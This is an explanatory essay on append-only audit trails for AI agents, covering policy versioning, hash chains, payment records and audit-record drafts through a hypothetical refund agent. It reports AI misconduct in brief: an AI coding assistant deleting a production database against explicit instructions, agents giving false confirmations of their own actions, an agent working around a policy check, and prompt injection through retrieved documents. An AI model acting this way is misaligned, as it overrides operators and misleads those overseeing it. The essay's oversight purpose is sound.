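# Append-only audit trails for autonomous AI decisions

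## What an audit trail is and what evidence on demand asks of it

An append-only audit trail is a record of what a system decided and did. Its keeper can add entries, but nobody can change an existing entry unnoticed. The idea comes from bookkeeping and computer security. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes an audit trail as a chronological record of system activities "sufficient to enable the reconstruction and examination" of the events behind an operation. The idea has a new use because some AI systems now send emails, change files and pay out money with little or no human approval of each step. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) applies the term to language models and broadens it to link technical facts, such as which model and settings were live, with organisational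 ones, such as who approved the release and who waived a check.

People usually consult an audit trail about a single decision, after a customer complains or a regulator opens an inquiry. The reviewer wants to know what the system received, what it did, who reviewed the result, which version was running, and what followed. Evidence on demand is the ability to produce, within a set time, a checkable file on any decision the reviewer picks. Most of the difficulty comes from not being able to choose the decision, because the organisation must then keep the right records for every decision at the time it is made. Brandes (2026) points out in *Record Sufficiency* that records staff write after a question arises are worth less, even when accurate, because a reader cannot tell them apart from a rationalisation.

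### A refund, and the terms it needs

In a hypothetical case, a shop uses an AI system to handle refund requests. Version 7 of its refund policy lets the system grant refunds of up to €200 on its own and promises payment within five days. On 2 March 2026, the system grants a customer €120. On 9 March, the shop adopts version 8, which extends the payment deadline to ten days. The bank pays the money on 11 March. A reviewer later picks this refund and asks whether the shop kept its promise. The answer depends on which deadline applied, and the reviewer can establish that only if the records link the decision to a policy version.

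The system in this story is an *agent*, an AI system that takes actions with little or no human approval of each step. Researchers define agents differently. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) includes a product only if it works with minimal oversight, pursues high-level goals (in practice, makes at least three tool calls on its own), changes its environment through tools, and handles under-specified tasks. The refund agent would probably fail the last test, since it does one narrow job, but that hardly matters for record-keeping because it moves money and somebody may want to know why.

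The language model inside an agent only produces text. The software around it, the *harness*, passes it the customer's message, carries out the tool calls it requests (such as "refund this order") and usually writes the log. The *operator* is the shop, which runs the agent and is responsible for it. A *record* is one entry describing one event. The *audit trail* is the ordered set of records from which an outsider can reconstruct a decision and check that nobody has changed the records since.

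A *policy version* is the exact text or code of the rules that governed the agent at a given moment, and its identifier. A *stated commitment* is a dated promise about future conduct or results, here payment within a set number of days. An *outcome* is what happened, preferably as recorded by someone other than the party that made the promise. The bank's entry for 11 March is therefore better evidence than a line in the shop's system reading "refund sent".

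Two cryptographic tools come up constantly in this field. A *hash function* computes a short fingerprint, the *digest*, from data of any length. Anyone who repeats the computation on the same data gets the same digest. Changing one character changes the digest, and with a sound function nobody can in practice construct a second text with the same digest. If a record from 2 March carries the digest of version 7, the shop cannot later pass off an edited text as the one it hashed. A hash chain extends this by including in each record the digest of the previous one. A *digital signature* links data to a signer, who computes it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that data. Neither tool shows whether the content is correct.

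### Why ordinary logs fail the request

The shop will almost certainly have logs. NIST's draft *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (2023) defines a log as a record of events within an organisation's computing assets, and lists its uses as investigating security incidents and finding operational issues. Such logs serve those purposes well, but a reviewer with a question about one decision needs something different from them.

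Producing evidence on demand is difficult partly because the information is scattered. Ojewale and colleagues describe an imagined bank whose assistant answers mortgage questions. Months after launch, a customer complains that they followed its guidance and then learned from the underwriters that the product was unsuitable. To investigate, the bank needs to know which fine-tuned model was serving that channel at the time, which prompt templates and settings were active, who approved the rollout, and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. In many current deployments, they write, these facts are spread across experiment trackers, build logs, configuration files and email threads. *NovaFabric* (2026), a proposal for capturing agent runs as evidence, describes the same problem with agents. Because a run is not a single artifact, any layer could be responsible for a contested output, and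 no layer alone holds enough information to rule out the others.

Engineers also leave out details they do not need. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data returned. In another example, an agent sends an email after querying customer records, and the log shows both actions. The log omits that the agent first tried a different email, ran into a policy check, rewrote the message and got a person's approval on the second attempt. Without those steps, an auditor cannot tell a clean run from one that worked around the rules. The paper also proves that if a rule depends on a field that no relevant record contains, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent complied, however many other events the log holds. For the refund agent, that field could well be the policy version. A line with an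 order number, an amount and a timestamp is adequate for debugging but does not settle the five-or-ten-days question.

Saving the whole conversation does not fix this. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, warns of what it calls the transcript trap. In its example, an internal assistant gives a correct answer about executive pay to someone who had no right to the data. The company has the prompt and the answer on file but cannot show what the system retrieved, whether the requester had permission, or whether any check ran.

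Some of what a reviewer needs would never be in a log. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) separates records *from* a system, which describe how it ran, from records *about* it, such as risk assessments, specifications and staff manuals. A file on one decision needs both. Organisations can also fail by having plenty of records about a system but none from it. *A Policy Is Not Evidence* (Kavalir, 2026) discusses a sanctioned law firm that promised human review in its policy but could produce no evidence that any had taken place.

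Finally, the operator can usually edit its own logs. Nian and colleagues rank protection from weakest to strongest: none, append-only, hash-chained, signed. Only two of the approaches they surveyed offered any cryptographic or tamper-evident protection. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it, and found none. Three kept an append-only log written by the runtime itself, and the other thirteen kept nothing of the kind. A language model made these judgements and had to quote file and line. A second vendor's model agreed on fifteen of the sixteen, so individual entries could be wrong, but neither model found a framework that passed.

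*Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post on a European Commission community site, describes the reader's problem as "can I believe this one without believing you". Its author is promoting an open-source checker, but the question is the right one. The law does not answer it. Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, from December 2027 at the earliest, but it does not specify which records would settle a given claim, as Zhao (2026) observes in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*.

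### Unchanged, complete, true

A log that nobody can edit solves only one of three problems, and people who sell or buy such logs often treat the three as one.

*Integrity* means that nobody has changed the records since the harness wrote them. *Completeness* means that every relevant event has a record. *Truth* means that the records match what happened. Financial auditors already make part of this distinction. Zhao cites the auditing standard ISA 315, which treats occurrence (the recorded events happened) and completeness (every event was recorded) as separate things to test.

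Dai and colleagues show that integrity does not guarantee the other two. They added a hash chain to the record kept by a coding harness called aider, then made aider falsify the record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified on all 28, as expected, because it protects whatever the harness gives it.

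Gaps also arise without sabotage. Another harness in the same work, SWE-agent, accepts only one tool call per turn. When a model sent several in one reply, the harness rejected the reply, requested a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. The record contained no false statements and looked orderly throughout. Dai and colleagues discovered the gap only because their test environment kept a second record outside the harness.

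Truth is the hardest to check from the record alone. Brandes, who worked on records of institutional decisions rather than agent logs, built automatic checks for whether a record is well formed and reports that a false record passes all of them. Establishing that a record is faithful requires evidence from outside it. People also introduce errors. Brandes notes that some of the 100 practitioners surveyed by Chappidi and colleagues described coworkers adjusting the timing and content of records, or falsifying them. If the shop's harness had wrongly recorded "paid on 6 March", a perfect hash chain would preserve the entry, and only the bank's books would show that it was false.

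### The proof drill

Operators could use proof drills to find out, before a dispute, whether they can answer a request about one case. Kostakis Bouzoukas, a technology manager writing in a personal capacity, proposed the drills in *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* (The Regulatory Review, March 2026). In these recurring exercises, a team drawn from several departments has a limited time to reconstruct one recent case that an AI system influenced. The team uses existing records to produce a compact file that an independent reviewer can follow from end to end. Bouzoukas borrows the idea from cybersecurity, where organisations run exercises because written plans do not show whether anyone can carry them out.

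The file has four parts. Bouzoukas calls the first one the audit trail, using the term more narrowly than usual. The right-hand column shows how each part applies to the constructed refund.

| Part of the file | What it holds | For the refund of 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Triggering input, system output, action taken, human edits, all with timestamps | The customer's request, the agent's decision, the €120 payment order |
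| System in force | Model or build identifier, governing instructions, key settings, approvals of material changes | The model then running, policy version 7, and who approved version 7 |
| Chain of reliance | The inputs that shaped the result and where they came from | The order data behind the decision, with their source |
| Accountability and learning | Named owner, checks made, monitoring for the period, reasons for and approvals of later changes | Who answers for refunds, why the term went from five days to ten on 9 March, and who approved version 8 |

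A hurried team would most easily make a mistake in the second row. Anyone who exports "the refund policy" after 9 March gets version 8, which was not in force on the day of the decision.

Bouzoukas suggests 72 hours as a starting point for some workflows, but says it is not a universal benchmark and that the window should vary with risk. He counts a case as AI-influenced only if a model's output changed its routing, priority or another consequential step, compared with the process without the model. Confidential material can stay redacted or under controlled access as long as a reviewer can still trace and verify it. If the team cannot produce the file in time, he treats that as a sign of a weak control, not as proof of wrongdoing, and the organisation assigns the control an owner and a retest.

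The drill seems a sensible, low-effort way to embarrass an organisation into keeping better records, but it has limits that the article does not dwell on. The team builds the file from the operator's own records, so a drill can succeed on a trail that is incomplete or false, for the reasons above. A team that chooses its own case will tend to choose an easy one. One case is also a small sample. If an operator could reconstruct only 90% of its decisions, a drill on one random case would still succeed 90% of the time, and it would take 29 random cases to have a 95% chance of including at least one that the operator could not reconstruct.

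The drill is a proposal, and no trial of it appears to have been published. The nearest measurement is a pilot by Solozobov (2026), in *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*. His motivating case is the July 2025 incident in which an AI coding assistant on the Replit platform deleted a production database against explicit instructions. The agent's action could be recovered afterwards, but perhaps not its authority, the policy it acted under or its reasoning. Solozobov ran a reconstruction tool over sample traces in six widely used formats, including those of Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, and graded whether each of seven properties of a decision could be filled in. Completeness ranged from 42.9% to 85.7%, or three to six of the seven properties. Most formats had a gap in the reasoning behind the decision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*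 (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors, advises agent developers to log that reasoning, including rejected plans.

These percentages deserve little weight as estimates. They come from one sample per format and a single annotator, who had also written the tool. The samples were demonstration examples shipped with the tool, not traces from live systems. A companion work, *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (2026), ran the tool on 140 synthetic scenarios and cautions that its results measure whether the method runs reproducibly, not how often real decisions can be reconstructed. Neither exercise gave a team a deadline and a case chosen by an outsider, so nobody yet knows what share of operators would pass a proof drill, or whether 72 hours is generous or tight.

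## What a decision record must contain

An operator can pass a proof drill on the refund of 2 March only if its harness recorded the necessary information that day. The table shows a trail that would be enough for this constructed case, from the customer's message to the shop's reply. Every record includes the case number 4471, a time, and the number of any earlier record it builds on.

| Record | Time | Stage | What the harness writes | Builds on |
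|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:14:02 | Request | The customer's message and customer number | – |
| 2 | 10:14:03 | Retrieval | The query for order 88213 and the full reply: price €120, customer's account number, goods back on 27 February | 1 |
| 3 | 10:14:05 | Proposal | Refund €120 for order 88213 to that account; the model's identifier; the reason the model gave | 1, 2 |
| 4 | 10:14:05 | Rule check and approval | Policy version 7, limit €200, verdict "allowed", no human approval needed | 3 |
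| 5 | 10:14:06 | Before execution | The exact payment order: amount, currency, recipient's account, request key 4471-A; status "about to send" | 3, 4 |
| 6 | 10:14:07 | After execution | The bank's reply: order accepted, bank reference B-90318 | 5 |
| 7 | 10:14:09 | Response | The message to the customer: refund granted, payment within five days | 6 |

The case number lets a reviewer pull these seven records out of many thousands, and the last column shows how they fit together. If the agent had first proposed €1,200, been refused and tried again, the last column would show which proposal the rule check in record 4 covered. The request key and the bank reference also appear in the bank's books, so a reviewer can use them to find the payment there. When several organisations' systems take part, each has to pass such identifiers on. The IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), a draft from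 the body that writes much of the internet's technical standards, has every participant write its own records and send audit context with its requests.

Record 2 keeps both the query and the reply because the agent acts on the reply. An attacker can hide an instruction in a document, and the agent may read that document several steps before the instruction causes any harm. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) therefore attaches digests of the sources an agent has retrieved to the record of each action.

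Records 3 and 5 are both needed because the call that runs can differ from the call the model proposed. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) tests cases where the software between model and tool alters a command. On Linux, for instance, a command shell can treat part of a typed command as a reference to an earlier one. One model encountered this in 14 episodes, 4 of which ended in a false confirmation, and another encountered it in 12, 1 of which did. Repairing the path between model and tool, while keeping the models' recorded actions the same, corrected 137 of the 173 failures in which the call had changed on the way and none of the 187 in which it had not. A reviewer who sees only the proposed call could therefore blame or clear the wrong component.

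The €120 refund did not need a person's approval. For a refund above the limit, record 4 would need to show who approved it and what that person saw. Zhao argues that an approval has to cover the arguments that set the action's effect, here the amount and the account. He gives little weight to a confirmation logged by the agent's own interface, which shows only that an interface event happened under somebody's account. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend storing the prompt shown to the approver and using a signature that ties the approver to the specific action.

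### Writing before and after the payment

Writing only one record for a payment, after the bank replies, would save space, but if the harness crashed just after sending the order, the money would move and the trail would have no record of it. Databases avoid this problem by writing a description of each change to a log before making the change. *LogAct* (2026) reviews this technique, called write-ahead logging, as a possible model for agents.

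A record's timing also affects what it can prove. Sharif (2026) points out in *Agent Audit Trail*, a proposed log format, that a record written after an action cannot prove that the action had to pass a policy check first. Similarly, a refusal logged only after the event is not evidence that the software refused anything at the time.

A crash between records 5 and 6 leaves a recorded intention with no recorded result. The order may never have left the shop, it may be waiting in a queue and take effect ten minutes later, or the bank may have acted on it and the reply got lost. The shop's trail looks the same in all three cases. *L3M* (2026) notes that an effect on the world and the record of its result remain two operations, so careful software does not remove the problem.

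The harness in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) fills the gap with an explicit entry, "outcome unknown, check before repeating", or stops until a person has settled the question. After a crash, even a call that never started gets this label. The harness counts a record as written once the operating system has it, without forcing it onto the disk, so a power cut could still lose the record. In three crash tests, the running command died with the harness each time. But commands kept running after a user pressed Stop and after a timeout, so an "interrupted" refund might still go through later.

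*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) proves that when a request can take effect late, no recovery rule is safe if it relies only on checking whether the request went through. If the bank executes the refund just after the shop's agent checks, the agent sees exactly what it would have seen had the order been lost. It sends another, and the customer receives €240. An idempotency key, a label attached to the request, prevents this if the bank executes at most one request per key and answers repeats with the original outcome. The agent can then resend under the same key until it gets a reply. The request key in record 5 is an idempotency key. The harness has to record it before sending the request so that it can find the same key after a restart.

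Existing recovery software is of limited use for agents. *LogAct* explains that "durable workflow" systems record the results of unpredictable steps and replay them after a crash. They depend on someone having laid out the steps in advance and written an undo action for each. An agent chooses its next step as it goes, and may run code that has no undo action.

### Full inputs, digests, or both

The table shows the refund's contents in readable form, but the shop still has to choose where to store them. If it puts every input into the trail in full, a reviewer can read what the customer wrote, check whether the order data showed €120, and run the case again. The drawback is that the trail then holds a copy of every customer's message and account number, which are awkward to erase on request because the trail is designed to resist alteration.

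With digests alone, a reviewer can reliably check whether a text is the same as the one recorded. If the customer still has her original message, the reviewer can hash it and compare the digests, though even a line break changed by an email program would prevent a match. If nobody kept the original, the reviewer can only work out the content by guessing. A reviewer who knows that the payment went to one of 5,000 customers could hash all 5,000 possible orders and look for the match. A snooping employee could do the same unless the shop salted the digest.

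Sharif's format allows inputs, outputs, tool parameters and reasoning in the trail only as digests. An operator that needs the originals "for debugging" must keep them in a separate system, linked by record identifier. Providing evidence on demand also requires that system, because the trail alone cannot show what the customer asked for or where the money went.

The prototype by Bindschaedler and colleagues combines the two. The trail holds small records with digests, and a separate encrypted store holds the contents. Each event has its own decryption key, so an operator can open three events out of a thousand for an auditor and keep the rest closed. Auditors can learn everything from this arrangement that they could from full storage, as long as the encrypted store survives. If contents are lost and no copy exists, nobody can recover them, so an operator could deliberately "lose" inconvenient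 ones. The digests would still show that they had existed. For the refund agent, this seems the best of the three choices, provided the shop keeps both stores for the same length of time.

### Two drafts and the missing recipient

Two Internet-Drafts, working documents published through the IETF, list the minimum contents of an agent's audit records, but neither is a standard. Sharif's is an individual proposal from a company called CyberSecAI. Version 01, dated 19 August 2026, expires in February 2027. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is further along. An IETF working group adopted it, then replaced it with its own draft on AI identity management, AIMS. The seven minimum fields in the table come from the earlier draft, dated July 2026, and the working group can change them.

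| Purpose | Agent Audit Trail, version 01: twelve mandatory fields | Predecessor of AIMS: seven minimum fields |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent | `agent_id`, `agent_version` | Authenticated agent identifier |
| On whose behalf | – | Delegated user or system, when present |
| What action | `action_type`, `action_detail` | Resource or tool accessed; action requested and authorisation decision |
| With what result | `outcome` | – |
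| When, and in which run | `record_id`, `timestamp`, `session_id` | Timestamp and transaction or request identifier |
| Trust or risk | `trust_level` | Posture assessment or risk state that influenced the decision |
| Before or after the act | `record_phase` | – |
| Place in the sequence | `parent_record_id`, `prev_hash` | – |
| Access withdrawn | – | Remediation or revocation events and their cause |

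The list in the right-hand column has no field for an action's arguments. Suppose the refund agent makes two payments, one to the customer and one to a stranger. Both records would show the refund agent, acting for the shop, using the payments tool to "create payment", with the action allowed and the risk normal. Both satisfy the minimum, but they differ only in time and transaction number, so nobody could tell from them which payment went to the stranger. By a result that Nian and colleagues proved, no amount of other logging makes up for the missing field. Kasselman and colleagues also require, in general terms, enough monitoring to reconstruct what an agent did. A careful engineer would take that to include the recipient, but a vendor could cover all seven items on the list without recording it. The draft is stricter about approvals. An agent must not treat a confirmation in its local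 interface as sufficient, and has to tie it to a grant from a separate authorisation server.

Sharif requires a digest of the parameters for every tool call, so the records of the two payments would at least differ in his format. But in his worked example, where a payment agent transfers £500, the record approving the payment cites a policy and gives the amount without including the recipient or a digest of the payment's parameters. The digest first appears in the record written after the payment. A system that approved a payment to one account and sent it to another could produce the same trail.

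The example also includes a record that is labelled as written before a sanctions check but gives the check's duration, 145 milliseconds, which nobody could have known beforehand. This is presumably a slip, but it shows that the phase label is only a claim by whoever writes the record. Sharif's first version, of March 2026, had no phase label, and he added it after people building on the format pointed out the gap.

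Three further details would trouble a reviewer of the refund:

- Sharif makes the model identifier and the policy reference optional, so a fully conforming record could leave open which rules applied.
- He insists on a record before every payment only for systems that EU law classes as high-risk, and a shop's refund agent would probably fall outside that class.
- `outcome` can be success, failure, timeout, denied or escalated, but not unknown. After a crash, Sharif wants an error record to mark the gap and monitoring software to close the session as a "failure". If the bank already had the refund order, that word would mislead.

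*Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) addresses the missing arguments. It is another individual draft, written as a companion to Kasselman's. Before dispatch, the system signs a record that commits it to the exact bytes of the authorised request. A paired closure record then gives the digest of the request the system recorded as dispatched. If the recipient changed between approval and sending, the digest would not match the signed record. The reviewer still needs the original request to learn who the recipient was.

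### Agent Flight Recorder

Most of these proposals come without measurements. Bindschaedler and colleagues built a recorder of about 1,500 lines of code and measured it. For each action it stores eight things:

1. the action the model proposed;
2. the policy checks, their verdicts and the policy version;
3. any human approval;
4. what actually ran, with exact parameters;
5. what changed as a result;
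6. the sources and tool outputs the agent had used, and whether it was working in a test or a live environment;
7. digests of the software involved;
8. for delegated work, which agent asked for it and with what authority.

This addresses the arguments problem because the record includes both the proposed and the executed parameters. However, a single record holds everything from proposal to effect, so the recorder can complete it only after the action. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't describe a separate entry written beforehand, so a crash during a payment could leave no record of it.

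To see what each part contributes, they ran five versions, each adding one layer to the version before it. They tampered with logs of 10,000 synthetic events at ten positions. In the table, a fork means the operator keeps two different histories and shows each to a different person.

| Version | Edits and deletions detected | Forks detected | Median time per event | Bytes per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
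| Plain log | 0% | 0% | 20.3 µs | 272 |
| + eight-field format | 0% | 0% | 6.0 µs | 476 |
| + hash chain | 90% | 0% | 48.2 µs | 477 |
| + a joint digest for every 100 events | 100% | 0% | 48.8 µs | 512 |
| + publication of that digest on a blockchain | 100% | 100% | 47.6 µs | 512 |

Without the published digest, nobody can detect a fork. Without the joint digests, an edit to the last entry goes undetected, because no later entry contains its digest. Removing the hash chain as well leaves no protection against tampering. The eight-field format adds no such protection, but it helps people find entries. In a simulated attack, a text search of the plain log for the relevant policy check returned 79 hits, of which one was right, while a lookup by field returned only the right one. A text search for who had delegated the harmful action returned 13 hits, of which one was right, and the field lookup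 again made no errors.

The search results somewhat overstate the format's benefit. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted the failures and wrote the queries themselves, and they concede that part of the gain comes from the search method. A mature logging product would be a stronger baseline than a text search. They also never removed individual fields, so the experiment cannot show whether all eight are necessary or whether another is needed. The customer's message, for example, has no field of its own.

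The full version adds little overhead, so overhead hardly justifies keeping thin records. It takes about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes more per event than plain logging. The slowest 1% of events take around 30 milliseconds, because the recorder signs a blockchain transaction after every hundredth event. On five real traces from a coding agent, 38 events in all, the full version added about 14 microseconds. At the assumed fees, publishing the digests for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a cheap secondary network, or $6,885 on Ethereum's main one. If the shop granted a thousand refunds a day, with seven records each and 512 bytes per record, the records would take up about 1.3 gigabytes a year, not counting the stored originals.

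### What the agent's stated reasons are worth

Record 3 includes the reason the model generated, for instance "goods returned, amount below the limit". Specialists disagree about whether to keep such text. The Singapore Consensus favours logging it, and Sharif provides an optional digest of it. Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave it out because it varies between model providers and versions and raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and because some providers may forbid customers to log it.

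A more serious problem is that the stated reason may not explain the decision. The model generates the reason as text, just as it generates the refund proposal, and nothing in that process guarantees that the text describes what caused the decision. The refund agent might have proposed the refund because the customer's message was insistent, or because every example in its instructions ended in a refund, and still have written "goods returned". A stored reason proves only that the model wrote those words at 10:14:05. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* reports false confirmations in which agents were wrong even about what had happened in their own session, which is easier to check than a motive.

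The model's written reasoning is still worth keeping where contracts and privacy law allow it. If the model had written "the limit is €500", the reviewer would have found a fault worth investigating. A reason recorded before the payment is also better than one requested in April, because the model would have to generate a new explanation and may have changed since the payment.

To find out what caused the agent's decision, the reviewer has to run the case again without the information about the returned goods and see whether the refund still goes through. This requires the full inputs and the same model version. It also requires many runs because, as *LogAct* notes, language models do not reliably give the same output for the same input. Even then, the results show only how the model tends to behave in such cases, so the cause of the 2 March decision remains an inference.

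A reviewer can be more certain why the shop's system let the payment through, because ordinary software compared €120 with the €200 limit in version 7. Record 3 holds the amount, and record 4 holds the limit and the verdict, so anyone can repeat the comparison.

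## Tying a decision to the policy and model version in force

Anyone can repeat the comparison of €120 with a €200 limit, but the result matters only if the limit was €200 on 2 March. Record 4 identifies the policy only as "version 7". If the shop keeps its policy in a shared document, an employee could have raised the limit from €100 to €200 on 3 March without changing the title. The label would then match text that did not exist on the day of the refund.

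### Labels and digests

A version label reliably identifies a file's content only if the people editing the file assign labels carefully. Mistakes can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. Two teams may each use "version 7" for different content, or a developer may think a correction is too small to need a new number.

A digest of the exact rules in record 4 is much stronger evidence, because the edit of 3 March would show up as a mismatch. The harness has to hash the rules it has loaded, since the copy in the company's files may never have reached the live system. The shop also has to archive every version it has ever run, so that the reviewer has a text to compare with the digest. It should keep the label too, because people need a readable name for the policy when they discuss it.

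Software often lets the operator choose whether to identify a policy version by a digest or an arbitrary label. Open Policy Agent's *Bundles* describes an open-source engine that evaluates written rules for other programs and loads them, with their data, in packages called bundles. A bundle can carry a revision, which can be any text. The documentation's example is a Git commit hash, which works as a digest because Git computes it from the files and their history, but the engine would also accept "7".

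Operators can also sign a bundle. The signature covers a list of the bundle's files with a digest for each, and in the documented example this list includes the manifest, which holds the revision. A reviewer with the archived bundle can therefore trace the revision to the exact rules. However, the documented checks would not stop an operator from signing two different bundles under the same revision, so even with a signature, a revision of "7" is a weaker identifier than a commit hash.

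### What needs a version

The refund policy isn't the only thing that shapes what the agent does. Ojewale and colleagues treat prompts, retrieval indexes, tool schemas and safety policies as versioned assets, and want each change to be traceable to a person and a time. For the refund agent, the list of versioned assets could look like this.

| Component | What the shop should fix | What an unnoticed change could do |
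|---|---|---|
| Rules | Digest of the rule text and of the limits it uses | The limit rises from €200 to €500 |
| System instructions, the standing text placed before each customer's message | Digest of the text | A new sentence, "when in doubt, refund", leads the model to propose refunds it used to refuse |
| Model build | Exact release and generation settings | A newer model accepts "I sent it back" as proof of a return |
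| Tool definitions | Digest of each tool's description and parameters | The amount field changes from euros to cents, and €120 becomes €1.20 |
| Retrieval index, the searchable store of documents the agent consults | Digest of a snapshot | An outdated page on return periods comes up first |
| Approval settings | Digest of the settings | Any supervisor can approve a large refund, where previously only the finance manager could |

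The harness can list the six digests in one file and put only that file's digest into each record, since including all six every time would be clumsy. Ojewale and colleagues want operators to preserve enough detail to tell when a change in configuration plausibly explains a change in results, but not every low-level setting.

This scheme works badly for the order database, and for the model if an outside provider hosts it. The database changes with every sale, so a version number for it would mean little, and the trail has to keep the actual reply to the agent's query instead, as record 2 does. With a hosted model, the shop has no copy to hash. It can record the provider's release name, but that label has all the weaknesses of "policy 7". The shop can show exactly which rules it ran, but it has to trust the provider about which model it used.

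### Finding the version in force on 2 March

Suppose the audit takes place on 20 April, when version 8 has been live for six weeks. The lookup works as follows:

1. Each time a version goes live or out of service, the deployment software logs the time, the server, the label and the digest. It has to do this at the time of the change.
2. The reviewer takes the time of the decision, and the server that made it, from the decision's own records.
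3. In the deployment log, the reviewer finds the last activation on that server before the decision and checks that no withdrawal came in between.
4. The shop produces the archived text of that version. The reviewer hashes it and compares the result with the digest in the deployment log.
5. The reviewer compares this version with the one named in the decision record, then repeats the search for the model, the instructions and the other components.

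For the constructed shop, which runs the agent on two servers, the policy entries are these (with invented digests).

| Time | Server | Event | Digest begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January, 09:00 | A and B | Version 7 activated | 3fa9 |
| 9 March, 08:00 | A | Version 7 withdrawn, version 8 activated | c41e |
| 9 March, 14:00 | B | Version 7 withdrawn, version 8 activated | c41e |

The agent decided on the refund at 10:14:05 on 2 March, so version 7 applied whichever server handled it. The deadline under that version was in calendar days and fell on 7 March. The bank paid late, on 11 March. Under version 8 the shop would have had until 12 March, so a reviewer who exported the current policy would have wrongly concluded that the shop had kept its promise.

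The fifth step provides a check on record 4, which already names version 7, because the deployment software and the harness write their entries separately. If the entries disagree, either a server was running outdated rules or one of the logs is wrong, and the shop should find out which. If the decision record leaves out a component, the reviewer can identify its version only by looking it up by date. Close to a changeover, though, a difference of a few seconds between two servers' clocks can put a decision under the wrong version.

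An operator can use the policy engine's status reports as a starting point for the deployment log. Open Policy Agent's *Status* describes reports that each running copy of the engine can send whenever it activates a bundle. Each report includes the copy's identifier, the active revision and the time of the last successful activation. An operator that archives these reports has most of the data the lookup requires.

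### Staged rollouts and changes in mid-course

Between 08:00 and 14:00 on 9 March, the version depended on which server handled the refund, so for one granted at 11:00 the reviewer needs to know the server as well as the date. If the shop had instead tried version 8 on a tenth of its customers, the reviewer would need to know which group the customer was in. Ojewale and colleagues include an event that marks each change in a rollout, so that an auditor can tell whether a disputed result came from a pilot, a partial release or full deployment.

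It is simpler for the component that applies the rules to record the version with every decision. Open Policy Agent does this in its *Decision Logs*, where each entry includes the policy bundle's revision at the time of evaluation.

Versions can also overlap without a planned staged rollout. Copies of the engine poll a server for new bundles, every 10 to 20 seconds in the documented example, and Open Policy Agent keeps rules up to date only "in an eventually consistent manner". A copy that rejects a new bundle because its signature fails keeps using the old one and reports the failure. A copy that restarts while the bundle server is unreachable can load the last bundle it saved to disk. If an operator reports switching versions at 08:00, some servers may therefore have still been using the old version after that time.

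The policy can also change between a decision and its execution. The agent granted the refund under version 7, but version 8 was in force when the bank paid it. Which version applies depends on what the rule is about. The €200 limit had to hold when the harness checked the refund and sent the order. The deadline was a promise made to the customer on 2 March, and it is hard to see why a policy adopted a week later should loosen it. Version 8 should in any case state whether it covers refunds already granted but not yet paid, because an effective date alone doesn't settle this.

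A queue makes it harder to tie a decision to one policy version, because the policy can change between the check and the action. For example, a refund of €120 might pass the check at 07:59:58, a new limit of €100 take effect at 08:00:00, and the payment order leave at 08:00:03. The shop could let the earlier check stand or repeat it just before sending the order. Either choice is defensible if the shop made it in advance, but the reviewer can tell whether the harness followed it only if the records of the check and the payment order both include the policy version.

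Two proposals are meant to shorten the gap. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) has the agent collect signed statements from independent sources before a high-risk action, for example that a piece of software has passed its tests. Each statement expires after a set time. He concedes that facts can still change before then, and suggests rechecking those that can change abruptly immediately before execution. The expiry applies only to the facts, so a change of rules in the meantime needs separate handling. In *Mandato*, Racioppi (2026) deals with withdrawn permissions. His enforcement software refuses all calls once its list of withdrawals is older than a fixed limit. A permission withdrawn since the last update can still let a payment through, but only until the list reaches that age.

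### Who approved the version

The digest of version 7 identifies the rules but doesn't show that anyone with authority had adopted them. The January 2026 framework of Ojewale and colleagues addresses this by recording three kinds of human decision alongside technical events. It covers a language model from training data and model selection through adaptation and deployment to monitoring. An approval permits something, such as the use of a dataset or a wider release. A risk waiver allows a departure from a standard control within a stated time or scope. An attestation is a statement that someone takes responsibility for, for instance that an evaluation is complete.

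Each of these entries records its owner, the reasons, the model or deployment it applies to, any conditions, and the supporting documents. Because the technical events use the same identifiers, a reviewer can check whether an approval came before the deployment it was meant to permit. For high-risk uses, an operator could also require an approval before the trail accepts a deployment as valid.

Suppose the finance manager approved version 7 on condition that somebody first tested the refund agent for fraud, then signed a waiver that let it run without the test until 28 February. Nobody did the test. On 2 March the agent is running without valid permission, even though the digest matches and the refund is below the limit. A reviewer with only the technical log would miss this, and one with only the finance manager's emails would struggle to tell which version was running.

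Ojewale and colleagues also wrote an open-source Python library as a proof of concept. A few lines added to a training script log evaluations, saved models, and the start and end of fine-tuning. Another component logs requests to a running model and its responses, mainly as digests. Managers enter approvals, waivers and attestations through a command-line tool. All entries go into one hash-chained file, which a short program can verify.

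This demonstrates that technical and human decisions can share a trail with little extra code. It is less convincing for deployments and configuration changes, which the lookup by date relies on. The library has a ready-made hook for training but not for these events, so a developer has to call a general logging function from a script or release process, and can forget to. Ojewale and colleagues illustrate the design by sketching queries that investigators at their imagined bank could run, but no auditor has tried it on a real complaint.

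### Reading, recalculating and re-running

A reviewer who has the right versions can do three different things, all of which people tend to call "reproducing" the decision.

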